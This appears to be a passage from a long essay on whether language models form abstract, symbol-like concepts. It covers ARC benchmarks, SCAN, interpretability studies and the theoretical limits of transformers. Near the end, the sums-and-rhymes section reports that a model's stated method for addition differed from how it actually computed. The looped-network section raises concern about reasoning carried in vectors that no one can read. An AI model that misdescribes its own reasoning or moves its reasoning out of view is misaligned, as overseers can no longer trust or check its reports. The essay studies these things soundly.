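Beger and colleagues tested three newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles in the style of ARC. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The models had to give the rule in words as well as the finished grid. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits standing for colours. At medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people, who worked with pictures.

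Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand into those that expressed the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in a way the designers had not intended, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a picture, and a human participant wrote almost exactly that. Gemini's rule was to rank the shapes by size, settle ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and delete the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, but it relied on digits that were supposed to be arbitrary labels, and it produced the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the digits that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be right.

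When o3 had access to programming tools, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. On this evidence, a model and a person with the same score may have learned different things from the same examples.

The gap between 27% and 7% may be smaller than it looks. The models saw digits, which have a natural order, while people saw colours, which don't. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from tables of digits, but nobody has tested this. They also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of these reflected unintended rules, the human figure would rise to about 26%. That is unlikely, because unclear rules are often just badly worded.

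In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid followed from the rule it stated, even when both were wrong. This makes it less likely that the models used some other rule and made up the stated one afterwards. But when the researchers gave each model the same 48 problems three times, its stated rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

With pictures instead of digits, the scores understated how often the models found the intended idea, rather than overstating it. Even with tools, o3 got only 29% of the grids right, but 40% of its rules expressed the intended idea. Gemini got 6% of the grids and 24% of the rules. The models often misjudged the size of the grid and had trouble carrying out rules they had correctly identified. Webb and colleagues had attributed the same kind of failure to GPT-4, identifying the pattern but being unable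 to produce the answer.

Beger and colleagues also ran a small test of a later model, GPT-5.2, on two official ARC sets, replacing each digit with a symbol (0 became an exclamation mark, for example). On ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC, the score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. They suspect that the model had trained on puzzles written in digits and come to rely on the digits. The symbols may also be harder to read, since software that splits text into tokens can treat a row of punctuation differently from a row of digits. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the easier set with labels it had presumably never trained on, so tricks that depend on digits can't explain most of its success there.

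### One right grid or ten

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. ConceptARC is a weak test of this because it has only three test grids for each set of examples. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles and used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles covering the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

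If the model's mistakes were spread evenly and at random, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of puzzles, since 0.635 to the tenth power is about 0.01. If it had either the whole rule or no rule for each puzzle, it would have solved all ten in about 63%. The real figure was 23%. The model probably had a complete rule for some puzzles, but for many others it had a rule that worked on only some grids, or made mistakes in applying the right rule. People make such mistakes too. Someone who got each grid right 95% of the time would complete all ten in only about 60% of puzzles, so the 23% would be more informative with a human score for comparison.

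Qwen did best on puzzles about position, with 83% for finding a centre and 73% for "above and below". It did worst on counting (33%), "same and different" (36%) and putting things in order (40%). Mondorf and colleagues suggest that drawing the counting puzzles with coloured stripes over the grid may have made them unusually difficult. Still, Webb and colleagues described a similar weakness in GPT-4. Much smaller networks also had trouble with "same and different" when each letter had its own input unit.

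The study also included a network with only about 18 million weights, trained solely on the examples in the puzzles. It got 18% of the test grids right with three examples per puzzle and 77% with 24, which was better than any of the language models did with three. Chollet's standard doesn't clearly favor either side, because his formula counts both prior knowledge and experience against a system. The small network needed eight times as many examples, but Qwen had already trained on an enormous amount of text.

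Mondorf and colleagues then examined the vectors inside Qwen after it had processed the three examples. They took one puzzle, a second that shared some property with it and a third that did not, and checked how often the first puzzle's vector was closer to the second's than to the third's. Chance would give 50%. When the shared property was the type of operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, the figure reached 73%. When it was the concept the puzzle was meant to test, such as "inside and outside", the figure was about 65% at the same layer. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations was still 72%.

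So the model groups together puzzles that look different but require the same kind of action, which is a form of abstraction. Its groups match the designers' concepts less closely, but the same may be true of people. A person who has just solved "recolour everything inside the box" might remember it mainly as a recolouring puzzle. Mondorf and colleagues note that they found only a correlation. To show that the model uses these groups to find its answers, someone would have to alter the vectors and see whether the answers changed, as Kim and Lee did with "a" and "an".

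### From grids to games

Scores on the official tests have risen fast. In 2024 the ARC Prize, a competition Chollet helped found, offered $600,000 for a program that could solve 85% of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The best entry solved about 54%. Soon afterwards, an early version of o3 that was not eligible for the prize scored 88% on a similar set with high reasoning effort, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

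These results rule out the simplest sceptical claim, that language models can only repeat solutions they have already seen. The puzzles in the test sets are new, so a system that solves nine out of ten must be working out most of the rules. But the results don't measure how much practice this took. Once a test's format is public, developers can produce thousands of similar puzzles and train on them, which increases the experience counted in Chollet's formula but is not reflected in the score.

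ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is an attempt to measure efficiency more directly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how it works. The system plays simple turn-based games without being told the rules or even the goal. The score for each level compares the number of actions it takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

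score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person needs 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Only actions that change something in the game count, so a model's score doesn't depend on how long it thinks before it moves. People solved all 135 games, while the leading AI models scored below 1% at launch.

Four months later Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the low score puzzled the company because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI blamed the software connecting the model to the games, which threw away the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the score rose to 38.3%. In a response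 quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out software made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report them clearly.

OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, depending on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard setup and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set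 to none.

The Standard setup is like playing a game while forgetting everything after each move except what is written in a notebook. It is the fairer way to compare models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement because the two scores come from different setups. But the higher score seems more relevant to whether a machine can learn these games as efficiently as a person, because the human players kept their memory between moves.

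ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. This is the strongest evidence so far against sceptics who take Chollet's definition seriously, because the games were unfamiliar and had no instructions, and Astra learned them with less trial and error than most people. More recent results also count against the sceptics. Faisal (2026), in the December news report *ARC Prize 2026*, says that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter. Faisal also gives the winning scores in that year's open competitions, where entries had to run offline, as 91% on ARC-AGI-2 and 73% on ARC-AGI-3.

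A sceptic can still object that the test counts only what happens inside the game. If a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model's efficiency in a new one partly reflects that practice. There is some evidence of this for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder compared its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over its predecessor. Opus 5 identified the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his test couldn't show what data Anthropic had used.

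Human players also bring prior experience. Most have played games before, and all have spent years handling real objects. Chollet's formula would, in principle, count this experience against them, but nobody knows how to compare it with a model's training. Until somebody does, ARC-AGI-3 can show that a machine learns a new game quickly given its prior training. Whether it would learn more efficiently than a person over a lifetime is a separate question, and the amount of text these models train on suggests that it wouldn't.

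These scores largely leave Mitchell's objection unanswered, because they record only actions and correct grids, and she asks which concepts produced them. ARC Prize says that Astra wrote down the workings of a game as logical rules, in a compact shorthand it made up as it went along. Researchers could compare those notes with human players' accounts of what they understood, much as Beger and colleagues compared rules for grids. Changing a game's labels or appearance without changing its logic would be an even better test, since a player who has the right concept should play almost as well.

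### Finding the analogy in the first place

These tests leave out a large part of analogy-making. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, describe several processes that psychologists distinguish. One is mapping, in which a person matches the parts of two situations, such as a planet with an electron and the sun with the nucleus of an atom. Another is retrieval, in which a person thinking about atoms remembers the solar system. Letter-string problems and grid puzzles supply the example and test the mapping. ARC-AGI-3 gives no examples, but it doesn't measure retrieval separately.

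The difficult part of making an analogy is often retrieval, or finding something to compare the problem with. The useful comparison may share no words or visible features with the problem, and a person has to find it among everything they know. People prefer analogies based on deeper relations when they see them, but they tend to remember cases that only look similar. A language model has far more to draw on than any person, and might be better at retrieval. To find out, researchers would have to describe an unfamiliar situation, ask the model for an analogy without suggesting one, and judge the comparison it produced. Copycat couldn't have taken such a test, because every puzzle it solved included the example to compare with.

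## Whether networks learn symbol-like rules

Test scores can't reveal which concepts produced an answer, so some researchers have looked for symbols inside the networks themselves. Nobody expects to find the word "John" written there. But a pattern of activity could do the work of a symbol if it met three conditions:

- It is independent of particular content. Whatever represents "the subject of the sentence" should be the same for a doctor as for a dog.
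- It can fill different roles. Whatever represents the doctor should be the same whether she helps somebody or somebody helps her.
- Altering it changes behaviour predictably.

The last condition matters most, because researchers can often read information out of a vector that the network never uses. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* describes networks that meet it. When the researchers replaced the vectors in several networks with the output of a fitted tensor-product equation, the networks' behaviour hardly changed. The researchers could also edit the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even when the researchers had fitted it only to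 sentences where "scientist" had other roles.

### "Jump" and "jump twice"

Earlier researchers mostly tested networks by looking at their outputs. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions. Its 13 words combine into 20,910 commands, such as "jump around right after walk twice". "After" means that the second half comes first, and "around right" means turning right four times and doing the action after each turn. The correct answer is therefore WALK WALK, followed by RTURN JUMP four times. Someone who knew the other words and had just learned "jump" could follow this command at once.

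Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and feed their own results back in as they go. Each test kept different commands out of training:

| Commands kept out of training | Best score on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All those needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All those combining "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
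| All those combining "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The networks were very good at recombining familiar pieces. One got about 93% of new commands right after training on 4% of all the commands. But even the best network failed on almost 99% of new commands containing "jump", although its training had included "jump" by itself many times.

"Turn left" was easier because the action LTURN is also part of the answer to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had produced it in many contexts during training. They had produced JUMP only in answer to "jump" alone. Inside one network, the vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but the vector for "jump" was not close to that of any other command. Adding eight longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised the score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A person who understood "twice" would presumably need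 no such examples. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

The test is a little unfair, as Lake and Baroni partly acknowledge, because nothing in the training showed that jumping was the same sort of thing as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Other designs soon did better. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a large improvement from handling word order and word meaning separately. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) also describes an improvement with convolutional networks, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

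### An invented language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead. They gave people and a small transformer examples of an invented language for coloured circles. Someone who has seen that "dax fep" means three red circles, "lug fep" means three blue ones and "zup" means a yellow one should answer "zup fep" with three yellow circles. The people got about 81% of the questions right and the network about 82%.

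The network had been trained on many invented languages, with the same words changing meaning from one language to the next. Memorising meanings was therefore useless, and the weights had to store a way of working them out from the examples provided. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that, after similar training with colours and animals, a network could handle combinations missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples were grouped together.

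Critics can object that Lake and Baroni tailored the training to the test. The network had practised on thousands of puzzles of the kind it would face. Some of the practice answers contained typical human mistakes, so the network's humanlike errors are not surprising. Lake and Baroni claim human-like systematicity only for networks "optimized for their compositional skills". Their method also failed completely on SCAN commands that needed longer answers than those in training.

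Children get practice with new words too, though not with thousands of artificial languages. The study is good evidence that a standard network can be systematic, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training would make one systematic. Large language models are a better test of that, since developers train them mainly on ordinary text.

### How an attention head copies a pattern

An attention layer contains many heads, each of which carries out the attention step with its own weights. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the token's current vector, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then takes a weighted average of the values:

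output = Σⱼ aⱼ**v**ⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(**q**·**k**ⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(**q**·**k**ₘ/√d)

Here **q** is the current query, **k**ⱼ and **v**ⱼ are the key and value at position j, and d is the length of a key. If the scaled match is 4 at one position and 0 at the other five, the matching position gets about 92% of the weight. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, while the values contain the information itself.

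If a text contains "wug dax" and later "wug" again, an attention head in an early layer can record in the vector for "dax" that "wug" came before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, can then produce a query at the second "wug" that matches this record, and copy "dax" as the prediction. This works like a simple rule because it applies even to pairs of words that never occurred together in training.

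### From words to variables and back

An induction head of this kind can't solve the following puzzle:

cat pen cat, sky jug sky, fog bus …

The answer is "fog", but nothing has followed "bus" before. Marcus's infants had learned the same pattern from sentences like "ga na ga". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, puzzles made of random words that followed either this pattern (ABA) or the pattern ABB. It got 95% right after two examples. They found three groups of heads that worked in sequence:

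1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the second "cat" find the first "cat". They pass on its position and very little about the word itself, so "cat" and "sky" both become the variable A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the text use the variables from the two complete examples to predict another A.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, and the model answers "fog".

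To find the heads that handle variables, the researchers copied activity from one run of the model into another. The run receiving the activity might contain "cat pen cat" and end with "fog bus", while the source run contained "pen cat cat" and ended with "bus fog". The correct answer is "fog" in both, so copying a record of the answer should change nothing, but copying the variable should make the receiving run follow the ABB pattern and answer "bus". Copying a fairly small number of heads pushed the model towards "bus". When the researchers disabled the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers didn't have this effect until almost all of them were disabled.

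These heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads, since the scores that identify the two kinds hardly correlate (0.13). But the variables are not perfectly abstract, because Yang and colleagues found traces of the particular words in the output of both the abstraction heads and the symbolic induction heads. They suggest that these traces might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others, as people do with Wason's card puzzle. The task was also very simple, with only two patterns and one relation, sameness.

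### Where the variables come from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on almost the same task. Webb also worked on the Llama study, so this study tests the idea in a new way but isn't independent confirmation. Li and Webb averaged a network's vectors at the third word over many ABA puzzles, and did the same for ABB puzzles. Then, in the middle of a new puzzle, they replaced one average with the other. The flip rate is the percentage of puzzles in which the network then gave the answer that fits the opposite pattern.

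With a vocabulary of 100 words and two patterns, the networks solved new puzzles, but their flip rate was only 5%. The flip rate rose to 95% with ten patterns, and to close to 100% with two patterns and at least 500 words. In another experiment, each word always played the same part in training, either A or B. The networks still solved new puzzles of that kind almost perfectly, but the flip rate fell to nearly zero. When Li and Webb reversed the words' parts, networks with small vocabularies failed, but those with large vocabularies did not.

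Two networks can therefore get the same score even though only one has the variable. This is Mitchell's distinction between performance and competence, measured inside the network. Whether a network has the variable can also change during training. Some networks with small vocabularies had a low flip rate when they first solved the task, but the rate rose sharply after much more training.

The design of the network mattered much less than the variety of the data. Removing transformer features that seemed useful for symbols made little difference, and even a plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100%. This partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know what would make a network systematic. If the data are varied enough, memorised associations stop working and a general rule becomes the easier thing to learn. Marcus could reply that all these networks, unlike his early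 ones, still used the same learned vector for a word wherever it appeared.

The small transformers also applied the rule differently from Llama. They had symbol abstraction heads, but instead of using symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads, they rotated the vectors to move the right word into the part of the space that determines the output. Two networks can therefore both represent variables but use them differently.

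### Analogies as directions in space

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a fuller kind of analogy, like the one between the solar system and an atom. They invented two groups of ten entities with the same relations inside each group, and added a token f that meant "the counterpart in the other group". They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on these facts but left out a tenth of the counterpart facts. The network first memorised the facts it was trained on, then learned to chain two of them together, and only later correctly predicted the missing counterparts.

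During training, the vectors for counterparts moved closer together, and the network learned to find a counterpart by adding the vector for f. With made-up numbers, if the sun is (1, 2), a planet is (3, 1) and f is (0, 4), then the proton should be near (1, 6) and an electron near (3, 5). The same f works for every entity, so it is independent of content, but it is a direction in vector space and gives only approximate answers.

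Networks failed to learn the analogies when there were too few kinds of relation, larger networks were not reliably better, and some networks learned the analogies and later lost them. Minegishi and colleagues saw similar signs in Google's Gemma 2 models, where the vectors for counterparts converged in the later layers as the right answer became more probable. But they acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational.

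Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved that the order in which a simplified transformer learns facts can affect whether it draws an inference from them. Suppose a network learns that finches and robins both have feathers, and then that robins are birds. It will conclude that finches are birds too, because its vectors for finches and robins have become alike. If it learns that robins are birds before it learns that they have feathers, it can get every training fact right and still not draw that conclusion. A program that stored the facts as symbols and had a rule for this inference would reach the same conclusion whichever fact it learned first.

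### Relations that models encode but don't use

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to …". The study kept only puzzles where the model knew both authors and could not answer "George Orwell" without seeing the first pair. To find out what a vector contained, the researchers inserted it into another prompt that made the model describe it in words. They could usually recover the relation "author of" from the vectors for "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" when the model answered correctly, but the relation was often missing when it answered wrongly.

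Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the errors. Replacing the first pair with one from a puzzle the model had solved corrected 32% to 38% of them, depending on the model. For the rest, they copied the vector for the second item, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of the word "as", which corrected another 26% to 38%. In those cases, the necessary information was in the model but had not reached the right position. People, by contrast, can usually apply a relation fairly easily once they have found it. The repair figures are probably generous, because the researchers reported the best result from many combinations of layers and used only three relations.

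*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) is much weaker evidence of unused knowledge than the repairs by Lee and colleagues, although the gap it reports looks much bigger. The task was to rank passages from Augustine's sermons by how closely they paralleled a given phrase, with 1 as a perfect score. A small classifier that read the internal vectors of a Llama model scored 0.93, while Llama models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when asked directly. However, parallel phrases usually stand next to each other, and a classifier that used only distance scored 0.98, so the first classifier may have detected little more than which phrases were close together. For analogies between whole stories, the Llama models scored about 0.35 with either method, so there was no gap.

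### Sums and rhymes

Anthropic traced longer chains of computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, used it to map which features influenced which, and checked the map by changing features in the original model.

Researchers found that a language model used two paths in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. An estimate that narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers is enough, because only one of them ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its written explanation was to carry the one, the method taught in school. Its actual method is partly rule-like, because the features for final digits apply to any numbers with those endings. The same features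 were also active in text that was not about arithmetic, where the model had to predict a year from a journal's volume number. But the size estimate does not work like a rule for manipulating digits.

The researchers also gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". This is an example of the third condition, because changing one representation altered a whole line in a sensible way. The examples may not be typical, since the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

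### Symbols, approximations or neither

One conclusion is that networks implement symbol systems. The Llama study supports this best, because the model's attention heads carry out recognisable steps of a symbolic program and the model fails without them. Yang and colleagues think their results vindicate the old claim that human-like reasoning needs symbol processing, though not the claim that it must be innate. But networks can keep traces of particular words in their variables and fail to pass on a relation they have already found, which a symbolic program would not do. Defenders of the symbolic view can attribute both to noise, as they do when people make mistakes.

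Another conclusion is that networks only approximate symbol systems. This fits the evidence better, including the arithmetic, where an exact rule for final digits works alongside a rough estimate. But almost any orderly behaviour approximates some set of rules, so the theory is useful only if it predicts where the approximation will fail.

The old distinction between symbolic and connectionist systems may also no longer separate the cases clearly. If a network learns a variable from data, both connectionists and people who always said that thought needs variables can cite it as support. The dispute over whether designers must build symbols in seems to matter much less now. But exact rules should still behave differently from approximate ones. An exact rule works as well for rare words as for common ones and doesn't deteriorate when a system applies it a thousand times.

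An experiment on the traces could distinguish between these conclusions. Researchers would find the variables for A and B in a large model and remove from them whatever depends on particular words. They would then swap the variables, as Li and Webb did, and test the model on common words, rare words and words in unusual roles. If the model did as well as before, or better, the traces would be noise in a working symbol system. If it did worse, the traces would be part of how the model reasons, and a purely symbolic description would leave out something the model needs. If the result varied from task to task, neither description would fit the whole model, and researchers would have to test each mechanism separately.

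## Whether a feed-forward network can approximate human thought

Applying a rule a thousand times in a row takes a thousand steps, and a language model doesn't have that many before it must produce its next token. This limit is why Hofstadter was surprised that deep thinking could come out of one-way signals. Signals in a transformer pass only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the tenth layer can affect the eleventh but not the ninth. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so it had 96 rounds of computation in which to choose each token. A longer question gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but adds no layers, and a hard question gets the same number of layers as an easy one.

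Brains face a similar limit when they work fast. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people recognise a picture or a word in about half a second. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel. Recognising your mother in a tenth of a second, which interested Hofstadter, leaves time for perhaps twenty. So a lot of perception needs few steps in a row, but thinking that takes people minutes is a harder case for a feed-forward network.

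### The limit on a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class is defined using circuits of simple gates, each of which switches on if enough of its inputs are on. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines a circuit's depth as the longest path from an input to the output. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length. Longer inputs may need more gates, but the number can't grow faster than some fixed power of the length. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, for example, because most of the work can be done in parallel.

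The proof makes three assumptions:

- The model has a fixed number of layers and answers as soon as it has read the input.
- The number of bits in each of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Real models are more limited still, because their precision is fixed.
- Solving a problem means getting it exactly right for inputs of any length.

The last assumption matters most in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their result doesn't rule out a transformer solving hard problems when the input is short.

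Tracking objects through many swaps is the standard example of a problem that tests the limit. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) starts with an apple, a banana, a cat, a dog and a hat in places A to E. Suppose somebody swaps the contents of A and E, then B and C, then A and B, then C and E. The places now hold, in order, the cat, the hat, the apple, the dog and the banana. Each swap acts on the result of the previous one, so the obvious method takes one step per swap.

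Tracking a light switch through many flips is much easier, because the order of the flips makes no difference and the answer depends only on whether their number is odd or even. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the swap problem with five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. Most specialists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can follow five objects through an unlimited number of swaps in one pass. The same problem arises in chess, if the moves are written only as pairs of squares, and in code that swaps the values of variables. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that a video of moving objects can encode it too.

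Combining the swaps in pairs is quicker than following them one at a time. Together, the first two swaps exchange the contents of A and E and of B and C. The last two exchange the contents of A and B and of C and E. A machine can work out both results at the same time, before it knows what any place contains. Combining them shows that the apple went from A to E and then to C. Four swaps take two rounds of combining, and 1,024 take only ten.

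Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this idea to calculate how long a sequence a fixed number of layers can handle. With 32 layers, as in some small open models, their construction handles up to 107 symbols. With 80 layers, it handles about 440,000. Each doubling of the length requires about four more layers, so the theoretical limit is far off for many practical purposes.

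But the calculation shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. When Merrill and colleagues trained networks on a version of the swap problem, a recurrent network with one layer learned sequences of every length they tried, while transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. The transformers also needed extra layers for a related problem that TC⁰ circuits can solve, so some of the difficulty may lie in learning. Problem size also matters when a model has to decide whether a chain of links connects two points. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one study in which leading models were almost perfect on small networks of points and another in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as those networks grew.

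Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside transformers they had trained on swaps. They found that the networks used the method of joining groups, sometimes combined with a shortcut based on counting the swaps. Each swap changes the arrangement from even to odd or back, so the count rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects. They found no sign that a network followed the swaps one by one. On this task, then, the answer to Hofstadter's puzzle is that the network does a sequential job by a less sequential method, one that people would find awkward to do in their heads.

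### Writing as a loop

All these limits apply to a model that answers immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their proof doesn't cover a model that takes its own output as input, as a chatbot does with every token it writes. If the chatbot lists the contents of all five places after each swap, each pass only has to copy a word from the previous list or exchange two of them, which is easy. A thousand swaps then take several thousand tokens. The text serves as the memory that a recurrent network keeps in its internal state.

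Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of *n* tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the swaps |
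| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about ten, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem where so few steps would help. With the number of steps in the last row, the model is as powerful as most practical algorithms require. But they assumed an idealised form of attention, and they expected that running a large model so many times would usually take too much computation. The results also cover only what a transformer could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) provides some experimental support. It tested four arithmetic problems, and in the three that had to be done in sequence, transformers could produce the right answers only by writing out intermediate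 steps.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering, usually by rewarding chains that end in a correct answer. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) credits this technique with most of the progress in AI reasoning over the previous two years.

A written token, however, carries little information. Llama 3 chooses each token from about 128,000 options, so each one carries at most 17 bits. A single vector inside its 70-billion-weight version has 8,192 numbers, which take up about 131,000 bits. Much of that is probably noise or repetition, but the model still has to reduce whatever it has just computed to one word or part of a word.

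The model retains more than the token it has just written, though people sometimes claim otherwise, because attention at the next position can still read the vectors from earlier positions. But information in those vectors can only move to later layers. A result from layer 60 at one word is available to layer 61 at the next, but not directly to layer 1. A late result can get back to the first layer only through the written token.

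Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman illustrated the difference in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They trained small transformers to write rows of dots before answering. The dots helped on some problems because each one gave the network another position where it could compute in parallel. But a dot carries no intermediate result, so the network can't build its next step on it, as it can with a useful word.

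### Loops inside the network

Developers can avoid the narrow channel by sending the vectors themselves back through the layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer transformer that runs its two middle layers three times. The signal goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so it gets eight layers of processing from four layers of weights.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models that ran their whole stack of layers four times. The models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, matched ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Looping made them much better at combining facts but didn't increase how much factual knowledge they could store, which was about two bits per weight with or without looping.

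The looped models can also spend more time on harder tokens. After each round, a small extra component estimates the probability that the model should stop. If it gives 30% after the first round and 60% after the second, the total probability of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72%. If a developer sets the model to stop once this total reaches 70%, it would answer after two rounds.

Researchers can add a loop to an existing model. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts a small feed-forward model, OLMo-2 1B, by turning some of its layers into a repeating core and then continuing its training with a varying number of repeats. In theory this is an efficient way to add steps, since Merrill and Sabharwal showed that about log *n* repeats are enough for the swap problem, while a chain of thought needs more steps. In practice, *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes looped models as fragile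 and says they tend to need substantially more computing power to train than comparable feed-forward models.

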